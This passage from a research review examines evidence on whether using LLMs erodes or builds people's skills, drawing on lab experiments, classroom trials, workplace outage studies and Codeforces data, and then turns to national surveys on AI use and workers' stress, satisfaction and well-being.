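The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with the LLM could meet this threshold by copying its answers, but equally weak people without it failed. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without the LLM and only 6 of the 191 with it. If none of the excluded people would have solved any test problems, both full groups would have averaged about 55%. Some of them would surely have solved a few, so the true gap probably lies between zero and 17 points.

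To address this problem, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a short test before anyone had access to the LLM. They excluded about 12% of one group and 13% of the other based on that test. The gap shrank to six points (d = 0.20), which is still unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence that LLMs make people give up comes mainly from the other two experiments.

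One of the three test problems had also appeared during practice. People without the LLM had usually solved it themselves a few minutes earlier, while people with the LLM may have copied the answer. Part of the six-point gap could therefore come from remembering that one problem.

In the repeated experiment, 61% of the LLM group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the harm is concentrated among people who take direct answers. That is plausible, but participants were not randomly assigned to ask for answers or hints; they chose how to use the LLM.

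The 37 people who said they had ignored the LLM solved 89% of the problems, 12 points more than the people who never had an LLM. Neither group had used one, so those who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. The people who took answers from the LLM may likewise have been weaker or less interested from the start. The groups had similar scores on the earlier test, but it had only three easy problems and may have missed these differences.

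In the reading experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts, five for practice and three for the test. The 13-point gap probably arose because people who had lost the LLM tried less hard. In that group, 8% of test questions counted as skipped, which included any answer given in under five seconds. A loss of reading skill is almost certainly not the cause, because adults don't lose that skill in ten minutes.

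Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels slower and harder. If so, the effect could build up with daily use. People may also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool in a study that paid them the same either way, and annoyance would probably fade. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they tested people immediately and only once.

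### Students' exams and essays

Studies in schools and universities last longer and often use real coursework. Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand high-school students one of two AI tutors, or none, while they practised mathematics. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other had instructions to give teacher-designed hints and withhold solutions.

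According to Fan's (2026) review of this research, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Students with the guarded tutor did 127% better in practice, but showed no clear loss or measurable gain on the exam.

The students who did worse after using the ordinary chatbot did not realise it. This would make the problem hard to correct, because people who think they are learning have no reason to change how they use the tool.

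Barcaui's 2025 trial had the longest delay before testing. According to Fan, 120 undergraduates studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional methods, and took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. Irritation at losing a tool can't explain an effect that lasts six weeks, so this is better evidence of weaker learning than Liu and colleagues' immediate tests. But it is one fairly small trial, and it concerns what students learned in the first place rather than whether they lost existing skills.

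In another trial, with 117 students, Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to how much the students knew afterwards or how well they could apply that knowledge. Records of their work showed that ChatGPT users checked their own progress less, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness".

Feedback from an LLM had a similarly limited effect in a trial with 459 tenth-grade learners of English. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that students who received it revised their essays slightly better than students who received none (d = 0.19). On a new essay, the feedback group was 0.13 standard deviations ahead, a difference that could be due to chance.

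### When unaided scores go up

Some trials have found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to read about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other generative AI, while the others could use only ordinary websites and the library. Staff watched both groups.

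On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the control group got 56.3% of the questions right, and earlier access to AI raised this by 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 standard deviations. A week later the students took a longer test and wrote a second essay, again without AI. The control group's test average fell to 49.5%, but the students who had been given AI were still 5.1 points ahead. Their essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question, although the difference in overall quality could have been due to chance.

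Cheating could explain some of the first result. About 5% of the control group broke the rules during the first test, and access to AI raised that share by almost 13 percentage points. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this accounts for at most a third of the gain. The advantage also remained a week later, so cheating on the first test is unlikely to explain all of it.

The AI group spent just as long on the task, but about 12% less of that time writing and 10% more reading and searching. They also enjoyed the work more. Gains were close to zero for students in the lowest quarter by grades or by SAT scores, so the average may overstate what some students gained from the tool.

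Contractor and Reyes sorted the students who had AI by their conversations. About half used ChatGPT mainly to explain things, and about a third used it to do the writing. Students who used it for writing produced much better essays while they had AI, but their advantage was gone a week later. Students who used it for explanations wrote slightly better essays a week later, though this could be chance. The contrast between the two groups is less clear on the knowledge test than the paper's discussion suggests. A week later, both scored higher than the control group, which had no AI, but the differences were not statistically significant (0.29 standard deviations for the explanation group and 0.19 for the writing group).

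Other studies also found gains that lasted beyond the session. Contractor and Reyes cite Lira and colleagues (2025), whose participants practised writing cover letters with AI and scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on a writing test 24 hours later. People can learn to write from good examples, and an LLM can produce one from a clumsy draft in seconds. In the small equation of skill, this is the case in which people learn more from watching the tool than from doing all the work themselves. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) found a gain of the same size when people modified code a week after learning with AI.

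Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Many of the experiments tested systems built for teaching or had a teacher guiding the students, so this average doesn't mean that the typical chatbot user learns more. For programming, a meta-analysis cited by Maier and colleagues found that generative AI made people more productive but had no significant effect on what they learned.

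### Can feedback prevent the loss?

Tutors that give hints instead of answers preserve the learner's practice. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer learning modes that work roughly this way. But withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and impatient learners can switch to an ordinary chatbot, as an analyst with a deadline probably would.

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to change how people use an LLM without restricting it. In August 2026, 704 UK adults practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test alone. Four of the five groups had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if someone explicitly asked for it.

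After each problem, two of these groups read a short note about how much of the work they had handed to the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. Two groups, one of which also read the notes, earned ten points for a correct answer with general guidance or no help, but only one point if they had asked for the full answer.

| Group | Problems on which people requested the full answer | Score on unaided test |
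|---|---|---|
| No LLM | – | 65% |
| LLM only | 18% | 62% |
| LLM with feedback notes | 13% | 67% |
| LLM with points | 15% | 58% |
| LLM with both | 10% | 64% |

The three-point difference between the first two groups could easily be chance. It doesn't contradict the six-point loss in Liu and colleagues' repeated experiment, because Maier and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect larger than six points. The assistants also differed, in that Maier and colleagues' participants had to ask outright for a full answer, which may have put some of them off. Only 39% of those with the LLM alone ever asked for one, whereas 61% of Liu and colleagues' LLM group said they mainly used it to get answers.

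The notes roughly halved the odds that someone would request a full answer, and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half (odds ratio 1.51). The confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.98 to 2.33, so it just includes no effect. The result counted as significant because the researchers had predicted an improvement and tested only for that. People who received the notes did about as well on the test as people with no LLM, so the notes may have prevented a loss, but they didn't make using the LLM better than working without it.

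The points did not clearly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores. They made people use the assistant less overall, but when people used it, they still requested the full answer most of the time. The points had no cash value, so a cash bonus might work differently.

In other designs, people do the practice themselves and the LLM comments on it. In a trial of 968 people that Fan describes, participants practised responding to others with empathy while an LLM assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. But open-ended prompts to reflect may be too weak for beginners. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who got direct feedback were more likely to revise their work than those who got only questions to think about. The reported result doesn't show whether the students could do better work alone.

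*Beyond Access* (2026) compares statistics undergraduates who used a guided LLM, an unrestricted LLM or no LLM. On one quiz taken without help, the guided group scored 23 points higher than the group with no LLM (confidence interval 5 to 39). On the final exam, it scored about 14 points higher than both other groups, but the confidence intervals included zero. The researchers call these results exploratory, and such large gaps in a small sample often shrink in repeat studies.

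It may also help to start work without the LLM. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked from a set of documents and got access to an LLM at different points. When they had enough time, those who had the LLM throughout remembered less of the documents (an average recall score of 2.03) than those who never had it (2.99). People who worked alone first and got the LLM late remembered more when they had more time, as did people with no LLM. When time was short, access made no significant difference. This gives an analyst a reason to read a client's files before asking an LLM about them, though remembering a document is not itself a skill.

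### What separates gains from losses

The best explanation for the mixed results is that people score lower when the LLM has done the work that the test later measures. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the LLM solved fractions and the test was on fractions, while the control group spent the whole session practising them. Shen and Tamkin's assistant could fix errors for people, and the largest gap between the groups was in finding errors. At Middlebury, the test asked about a topic, and the LLM mostly explained that topic or did some of the writing, which left students more time to read.

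By this reasoning, an analyst who has an LLM clean the data and uses the time saved to study the results may learn less about cleaning data and more about interpreting results. Whether that is a good exchange depends on whether the analyst will ever have to check the cleaning.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than its intuitive appeal suggests. The programmers, adults and students who asked for explanations generally did better than those who asked for finished work, but in every case they chose how to use the tool. Bastani and colleagues randomised the type of tutor, but their guarded version both withheld solutions and included hints from teachers, so either change could have helped. The notes in Maier and colleagues' study reduced requests for answers but also reminded people to check their own understanding, which could improve learning by itself.

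Incentives may matter as much as the tool. Students at Middlebury earned a ticket in a prize draw for each correct answer and could not leave until 50 minutes had passed, so they had a reason to learn and little reason to hurry. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were paid a fixed fee and told to work quickly. Most workplaces reward finished work more directly than they reward learning, so the results for programmers may be a better guide to what happens at work. No trial has tested the effect of incentives by giving the same LLM to two groups with different incentives.

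### Minutes of practice and years of work

None of these trials shows that experts lose skill by using LLMs for years. Most of the participants were students or people learning something new, so most of the losses were failures to learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the experiments don't by themselves establish durable skill loss. It also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which people did better with assistance but afterwards showed no loss of skill and no learning.

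Adults who already knew fractions did six percentage points worse after using an LLM, but ten minutes is too short for skills to fade through disuse. If every session caused the same loss, a few days of homework help would leave a person unable to do fractions. Something faster must explain the drop, such as missed practice or less effort. Researchers therefore can't calculate a yearly rate of skill loss by multiplying a short-term effect like this one.

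The effect on experts could also be larger or smaller than the effect on novices. A senior analyst has years of practice and can often tell when code looks wrong, so they may think more than a beginner does while using an LLM. But someone who already knows how to do the work may feel safer delegating all of it, and then never practise. The pilots kept most of their ability to fly by hand but struggled to navigate without the computer, and a ten-minute experiment on beginners would not have predicted that.

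Shen and Tamkin did not test an agent, but they expect that people would learn even less from one than from a chat assistant, because users wouldn't have to think through each request.

Short trials can't rule out a slow loss either. If skill declines as gradually as in the small equation, an afternoon's experiment would show almost no change, even in an analyst who will eventually lose a lot of skill.

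## Skill in workplaces where LLMs are in daily use

If LLMs slowly change people's skills, the change should be visible in people who have used them at work for months. But employers rarely test their staff without the tool, so most workplace studies measure only assisted performance. One exception is a study of a customer-support operation whose AI assistant sometimes crashed, leaving staff to work without it.

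### When the assistant went down

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines. Some of the agents received an AI assistant, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. It was based on the language model GPT-3 and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least skilled gained the most.

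The assistant occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020 an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle, and the share of chats without any suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%.

These unplanned outages let the researchers test how agents performed without the assistant, by comparing the length of their chats during outages with the length before they had it. Agents should have stayed faster than before if they had learned from the assistant, but no faster, or even slower, if they had only come to depend on it.

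During outages, agents' chats were still 15% to 25% shorter than before the assistant was introduced. Agents who had used it for three months were faster during outages, but those who had used it for only a month had hardly improved. The gain appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who had mostly ignored them showed no improvement during outages, even after months of access.

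Agents also get faster with experience, but those who ignored the suggestions gained experience too, so experience probably doesn't explain the whole result. However, agents chose how closely to follow the assistant, so it is harder to rule out that people who try out advice learn faster from any source.

Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and customers may have brought different problems at those times. When the assistant was working, chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before. Taken literally, the two figures mean agents were faster without the assistant than with it, which is hard to believe.

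Brynjolfsson and colleagues also knew only how long each chat during an outage took, not whether it solved the problem. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in customer service at Alibaba, in which an AI assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings but didn't reduce how often customers had to try again. The Alibaba study left long-run learning and deskilling to future research.

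Despite these limits, the outages provide the best evidence that people can learn from an LLM on the job. The assistant often had nothing to suggest, and agents followed only 38% of its suggestions on average. When they followed one, they saw at once how the customer reacted, while their managers could review only a few chats a week. In terms of the small equation of skill, these agents delegated little and probably learned a lot from watching. An analyst who hands a whole report to an AI agent delegates far more and sees fewer of the steps.

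The outages provide less evidence about experts. Agents with more than a year in the job solved no more problems an hour with the assistant than without it, and the quality of their chats fell slightly, yet they followed more of its suggestions over time. The outage comparison groups agents by how closely they followed suggestions rather than by skill, so it can't show whether the best agents got worse at working without the assistant.

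### Other cases of working without the tool

*Beyond Code* (2025) describes an earlier study of software developers in Italy who lost access to ChatGPT. Over a short period, the quantity and quality of their work did not change significantly overall, and less experienced developers did better without it. This is evidence that the developers had not quickly become helpless, though people can keep up their output by working longer or using another tool.

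In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent LLM users worked without LLMs for four days and kept diaries. They ran into gaps in how they carried out tasks, but working by themselves also led them to reclaim professional values. The gaps could reflect lost skill, a broken routine or tasks they had never learned to do alone, and four days of diaries can't distinguish between these explanations.

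Autor and colleagues (2026) came closer to a proper test with a three-month experiment on practising patent lawyers, reported in Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). AI improved the lawyers' drafting while they had it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it matched the control group on average, but more of them produced either good or poor work. Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. The call-centre assistant, by contrast, helped novices most, so the benefit to beginners may depend on how much of the thinking the tool leaves to them.

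### Years of practice on Codeforces

Yao's own study covers a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and enter contests that give them a rating.

Codeforces doesn't record AI use, so Yao inferred it from patterns in people's practice. A programmer working without an LLM often submits a program, sees it fail, finds the error and tries again. One who pastes in an LLM's program is more likely to succeed the first time, but less likely to fix a failed program quickly, because it is hard to correct code you didn't write. Yao combined three signs into one score: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer new attempts within 30 minutes of a failure.

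A high score could come from someone who lets AI replace practice or from someone who practises hard and uses AI for hints and explanations. Yao calls the first use a substitute and the second a complement, and tried to separate them indirectly by looking at users who had also reached the finals of two international contests, the ICPC for university students and the IOI for school pupils. Both have qualifying rounds and supervised finals without AI. Yao assumed that people who used AI as a substitute would rarely qualify, so the finalists should mostly have used it as a complement.

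Among non-finalists, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain 18 points smaller after ChatGPT's release, or about 6% of the average gain of 300 points. There was no clear relationship among finalists. The table breaks down the same estimate by when people entered their first rated contest.

| First rated contest | Not finalists | Finalists |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | −6 (not significant) | −4 (not significant) |
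| 2019–June 2021 | −16 | 0 (not significant) |
| June 2021–2024 | −34 | +20 (not significant) |

The gap between the groups is widest among those who learned to compete when AI coding tools were available, as Yao's explanation predicts. In the university contest, recent entrants whose practice had shifted more towards the AI-like pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams. But this result comes from only 67 people and could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

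Nobody observed whether or how either group used AI. Someone who practises on problems that are too easy would also get a high score and improve slowly. The main analysis adjusts for people's earlier ratings but not for how hard their practice problems were. The shift in practice didn't coincide with the release of ChatGPT or of GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant. It was also absent on the easiest problems, where AI was most likely to answer correctly.

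Dropout is another weakness. After ChatGPT's release, 43% of finalists practised too little to be included, compared with 34% of others. When Yao relaxed the activity requirement as far as possible, a high score predicted smaller gains for finalists too. Yao calls the result suggestive, which seems right. Even if AI is the cause, smaller gains suggest never-skilling rather than skill loss, since these people were still improving.

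### What workers say about their own skill

Oviedo-Trespalacios, Laksanadjaja and Torkamaan (2026) interviewed 38 professionals in the Netherlands, including consultants, academics, engineers and civil servants, for *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation*. About 70% said that using AI had not really changed their skills, but about 80% expected that it could harm professional skills over time. Few thought they depended on it too much.

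People who report no change in their skills may still have missed a chance to learn new ones, which is called never-skilling. One participant had AI draft a text in an unfamiliar style and felt no less skilled afterwards, "but I also didn't learn anything new." Another got fewer comments from colleagues because AI had improved their drafts so much, and so had less feedback to learn from. About half of the participants had changed their minds about which skills mattered. One was no more worried about losing some skills than about having worse handwriting.

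Studies of software developers give a more positive picture, partly because of the questions used. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 331 developers at Microsoft, collected in August 2026, about whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. In 45% of answers, developers described doing familiar work faster, and in 37% they described work that had been out of reach. Another 12% described new work, such as directing AI agents.

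A question about new abilities can't measure lost ones or establish what developers can do alone. A back-end programmer who now builds web pages with an LLM may have learned how to make them, or may need the same help next time. One developer worried about missing more of the AI's errors as their knowledge of the field went out of date. Choudhuri and colleagues use the term "hollow orchestrator" for a developer who still approves the work but can no longer follow it.

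For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. Many could now work outside their specialism, but some feared losing the deeper skills needed to write and judge code. One senior employee noticed that junior colleagues came with questions less often. More than half of respondents said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, so most were still checking what Claude produced.

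The respondents work for the company that makes the tool, and the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, begins with a space for their names. Both could make their answers more positive. The previous year's figure also comes from respondents' memory, not from an earlier survey.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers from many professions about 936 tasks they had done with AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Respondents also described a shift from doing tasks to checking and combining the AI's output.

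Lee and colleagues measured whether people thought they had done any critical thinking and how much effort it took. This doesn't show that AI weakens critical thinking, because people can do less of it on a task without becoming less capable of it. It is also unclear whether trust in the AI leads people to check less, or whether people who check less find fewer errors and so keep their trust.

### Why people may not notice

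People who always have a tool get few chances to find out what they can do without it. The Finnish accountants discovered their gaps only after their software was gone, and the students in Bastani and colleagues' trial didn't realise they had learned less. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a year-long study of clinicians who used an AI system to plan treatment. Early gains in efficiency hid a gradual decline in their judgement, which that study calls "intuition rust".

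People can misjudge even their own speed, which is easier to notice than skill. Choudhuri and colleagues also cite a trial by METR in which experienced developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed they had been faster. Self-reports could also exaggerate harm, since someone who has read a lot about deskilling may blame AI when they forget a command they would have forgotten anyway.

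Repeating a survey doesn't solve this. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, with some people leaving and others joining. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%.

In the study, accuracy fell from 95% to 81%, 67% and 48% across four mathematics problems of increasing difficulty, so the drop isn't a decline over time. These figures don't measure unaided ability either, because respondents could use ChatGPT on the problems. Most of the other measures concern confidence. On the hardest problem, respondents' confidence in their answers exceeded actual accuracy by about 35 percentage points, but only those who had used ChatGPT rated their confidence, so the two figures may describe different people. The study also had no group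 that worked without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the overconfidence.

### Millions of conversations, few tests

Fan argues that the problem is wider than these surveys. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, which show what people ask for and what they get back, but not what they could do alone. Trials measure unaided ability, but in groups of about a thousand people at most, usually students or beginners. Fan claims only that existing data can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

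Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent, and finds that people with more expertise in a subject succeed more often. However, session records can't show whether the same people are gaining or losing expertise as they use the agent. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, treats the gap between assisted performance and retained competence as a principle for organisations as well as individuals, although the studies behind it tested only individuals.

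Some websites, such as Codeforces, have both large samples and test results because testing is part of what they do. Fan also cites a study by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised tests, so the unsupervised scores alone would have suggested that students were learning more.

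Fan proposes a study that would link students' conversations with an ordinary chatbot to their later test results. Students would agree to share the conversations from their coursework and take a test before the study. Software, checked against human coders, would sort each exchange by topic and by who did the planning, writing, checking and correcting. Students would then take tests on the same topics without AI, some immediately and some after a delay. The tests would include unfamiliar kinds of problems.

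This part of the study could show that heavy delegators learn less, but not that delegation is the cause. Fan would therefore also randomly assign students to an AI that gives answers, gives hints, comments on their attempts or only evaluates those attempts. A longer version would follow students across several courses to see whether any effect fades or grows.

The study would have to be large. Fan expects effects of perhaps d = 0.1 to 0.2 in ordinary use, compared with about 0.4 in some trials. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 100 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4, but nearly 1,600 in each to detect 0.1. Students in the same course also resemble one another, which raises the number needed. Fan earlier tried to compare styles of use with public data on 181 students, but the sample was too small.

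Fan wants to keep the data from the instructors who grade the students, and to let students refuse without penalty. A workplace study would similarly need to keep its data from managers who decide on pay and promotion, because few analysts would willingly help their employer find out what they can no longer do. It should also include experienced staff, since a study of students mostly measures never-skilling. A firm could start by switching off its assistant for randomly chosen employees for a few hours at a time. This would repeat the customer-support comparison without the uncertainty about which customers happened to write in during a crash.

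## National surveys and panels on AI and workers' health

Governments and polling companies regularly survey large samples of workers about their health, stress and job satisfaction, and some now ask about AI too. These surveys include people whom workplace studies miss, such as those who rarely use AI or dislike it. Some also follow the same people year after year, so researchers can see whether their answers change.

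### German workers before ChatGPT

The longest record comes from Germany, where Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) used a panel survey covering 2000 to 2020 and measured exposure to AI mainly by occupation. Khan, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, summarise the study as finding that exposure had no sizeable negative effect on workers' well-being or mental health, and that their health improved somewhat. Nakavachara (2025), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, specifies that workers in exposed occupations rated their own health better and were more satisfied with it. Giuntella and colleagues attribute the improvement to lighter physical work. This fits the earlier study, also co-written by Giuntella, which found that industrial robots made German jobs less physically intense.

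An occupation's exposure score measures how much AI could affect its work, so an analyst whose employer has bought no AI gets the same score as one who uses it every day. Comparing workers by exposure therefore probably understates any effect of use, good or bad. Among workers who said they used AI tools themselves, Giuntella and colleagues found a modest but consistent decline in satisfaction with life and work.

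The data end almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, so they predate the everyday use of LLMs. The explanation for the better health also doesn't apply to LLM users such as analysts, whose jobs involved no heavy lifting before they used AI. The study is reassuring about earlier kinds of AI in Germany but provides almost no evidence about chatbots.

*Artificial Intelligence and Worker Stress* (Koch and Lodefalk, 2025) found that AI and robots were associated with less stress among workers in Germany. This finding should also be read with caution, since Koch and Lodefalk describe their evidence as suggestive and robots can relieve people of work that an LLM can't.

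### Stress and satisfaction in Finland

Two Finnish studies from 2026 seem to disagree. *AI and Stress* (Dang and Huynh, 2026) used propensity score matching, which here means comparing AI users with non-users whose characteristics suggest they were about as likely to use AI. AI users were 4.4 percentage points more likely to report stress, an increase of 25.6% over the baseline, which implies a rise from about 17% to 22%.

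The extra stress was concentrated among men, union members, people who don't supervise others and employees of medium-sized workplaces. AI users also did more unpaid work and were more intensely absorbed in their work, but they felt no less secure in their jobs. Dang and Huynh conclude that the stress came from work intensification rather than fear of replacement.

*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) analyses Statistics Finland's 2023 survey of working life, which had 5,742 respondents and a response rate of 71%. Only 9% used AI in their own work, and fewer than 2% said it was definitely an essential part of their job. The paper examines job satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5, and work engagement, measured by asking whether people felt enthusiastic about their work, happy when deep in it, and strong and vigorous on the job.

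The table shows how far AI users were above or below people without AI. Both scales have a standard deviation of about 0.85.

| | No adjustment | Adjusted for worker and job | Also adjusted for development opportunities, colleagues and supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction, all AI users | +0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Job satisfaction, AI essential to job | +0.18 (not significant) | +0.14 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
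| Engagement, all AI users | +0.22 | +0.10 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Engagement, AI essential to job | +0.40 | +0.31 | +0.16 |

AI users were more satisfied with their jobs than other workers, mainly because they had different kinds of jobs. Managers and professionals were much more likely to use AI than people in service, construction or transport work. After adjusting for such differences, Bryson and colleagues found no systematic link between AI use and job satisfaction, but AI users were still more engaged.

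The difference in engagement for AI users as a whole disappears in the last column, which adjusts for people's chances to develop at work, relations with colleagues and supervisor's support. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer if good workplaces both support their staff and adopt AI early, but it removes part of a real benefit if AI itself gives people more chances to develop. The link for people who consider AI essential remains, at about half the size, but it is based on only 99 respondents, and enthusiastic people may be more likely to make AI essential to their jobs.

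### Why the Finnish results differ

The two studies measured different outcomes, and both could be right. If AI use made 4 in every 100 users stressed, and each of them rated the job a full point lower as a result, average satisfaction among users would fall by 0.04 points. The estimate for all AI users in the 2023 survey has a margin of error of about 0.09 points, so Bryson and colleagues could easily have missed such a change.

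Their engagement scale may reflect some of what Dang and Huynh found. People who are happiest when absorbed in their work score high on engagement, and they may also work unpaid into the evening. An analyst could find the job more absorbing with an LLM and be as satisfied as before, yet be more stressed.

Timing may also matter. In 2023, most Finnish users had worked with ChatGPT for a year at most, if at all, and a survey from another year would cover different tools and users.

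Matching and regression differ less than they seem to, since neither can adjust for differences that the survey didn't record. Matching compares users only with similar non-users, while regression, which Bryson and colleagues used, draws on the whole sample and assumes that each characteristic has the same effect on everyone. The choice of characteristics to adjust for probably matters more than the choice of method. For example, Bryson and colleagues adjusted for self-rated health. If AI use made people stressed and stress made them feel less healthy, this adjustment would hide part of the harm.

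Fear of replacement could still affect some users. In the 2023 survey, 15.5% of AI users thought technology might soon replace their contribution at work, compared with 5.4% of people in workplaces without AI, and those who saw this threat were less satisfied with their jobs. But the overall share had hardly changed since 2018, when it was 7.9%. People who were worried in 2018 didn't later change occupation more often than others, and 2020 was the only year in which they became unemployed more often.

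### Asking workers what AI has done to them

Other surveys ask workers directly whether AI has changed how they feel, and the answers are mostly positive. In a survey by SAK, a confederation of Finnish trade unions, employees more often described AI's effects on stress and the pace of work as positive than as negative.

Nakavachara used a larger survey, which the OECD conducted in seven countries in January and February 2022, also before ChatGPT. It covered workers in manufacturing and finance, and Nakavachara kept only those whose companies used AI. Just over half of them said AI had improved mental health at work. AI users were more likely than non-users to report an improvement in mental health (by 12.8 percentage points), enjoyment of the job (21.3 points) and physical health and safety (9.2 points). Adjusting for job satisfaction reduced these differences only slightly.

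However, users reported how AI had changed their own mental health, while non-users reported how it had changed that of workers in their company. A person who doesn't use AI may not know how colleagues feel about it, and Nakavachara counted "don't know" as no improvement. Part of the 12.8 points could therefore come from non-users who were unsure.

The analysis also can't detect harm, because it puts people whose mental health "worsened a lot" in the same category as those who noticed no effect. If AI improved mental health for many users, the result would look the same whether it had no effect on the others or made a few of them much worse.

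The reported benefits varied by age and sex. People born between 1981 and 1996 reported the largest gains, while those born from 1997 onwards reported no gain except more enjoyment. Women reported larger gains in mental health, and men in physical health. This difference may be due more to jobs than to sex, because men in the sample more often worked in manufacturing, where AI has more physical work to take over.

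### AI as a manager

The study by Khan and colleagues uses survey responses from 8,065 employees in 27 EU countries, collected in April and May 2024. It measures algorithmic management, not workers' own use of AI as a tool. Respondents said how often digital technologies, including AI, carried out six management activities at their workplace: hiring, allocating tasks, scheduling, monitoring, assessing performance and enforcing safety measures. A warehouse worker who has never used a chatbot could therefore score higher than an analyst who uses one all day but has a human manager.

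Employees with more exposure had slightly lower well-being, but only after Khan and colleagues adjusted for digital skills. Well-being was 0.07 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of exposure, or 0.05 lower when they compared people only within countries. Without any adjustment there was no association, because more exposed employees tended to have more digital skills, and employees with more of these skills had higher well-being.

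Khan and colleagues expected exposure to AI to lower people's well-being by making them see AI as a threat, but the data didn't support this strain pathway. More exposed employees found AI very slightly less threatening, and this link was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for people in the same country giving similar answers.

This is weak evidence that AI causes no strain, because the survey didn't measure strain. Its questions about threat covered whether AI destroys or steals jobs and harms communication between colleagues. Khan and colleagues also asked whether AI increases the pace of work, but dropped the question because their statistical model fitted better without it. That question came closest to measuring work intensification, which Dang and Huynh consider the main cause of stress. The measure of well-being combines satisfaction with life and trouble paying the bills,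 so a tired but well-paid employee could score high.

Higher well-being was linked more strongly to employer-provided tools or training for new technology than to any other feature of the workplace. This link was weaker for people who described themselves as working class than for the middle class, though not in every version of the analysis. Employers who pay for training may also treat their staff better in other ways. Training didn't weaken the link between exposure and lower well-being, but that link was about three times as strong among employees with low digital skills as among those with high digital skills.

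### The same American workers over time

Gallup's panel in the United States covers the most relevant period. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses answers from 33,743 workers between 2023 and early 2026, when the share who used AI daily or a few times a week rose from 10% to 27%. Workers reported how often they felt burned out at work, how satisfied they were with their employer, and whether their organisation had communicated a clear plan for using AI. They also answered several questions that Gallup uses to measure engagement.

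The table compares frequent users with people who rarely or never used AI, in standard deviations.

| | No clear AI plan | Clear AI plan |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout, all workers | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Engagement, all workers | −0.01 | +0.20 |
| Job satisfaction, all workers | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| Burnout, people who changed employer | +0.27 | +0.04 |
| Job satisfaction, people who changed employer | −0.24 | −0.02 |

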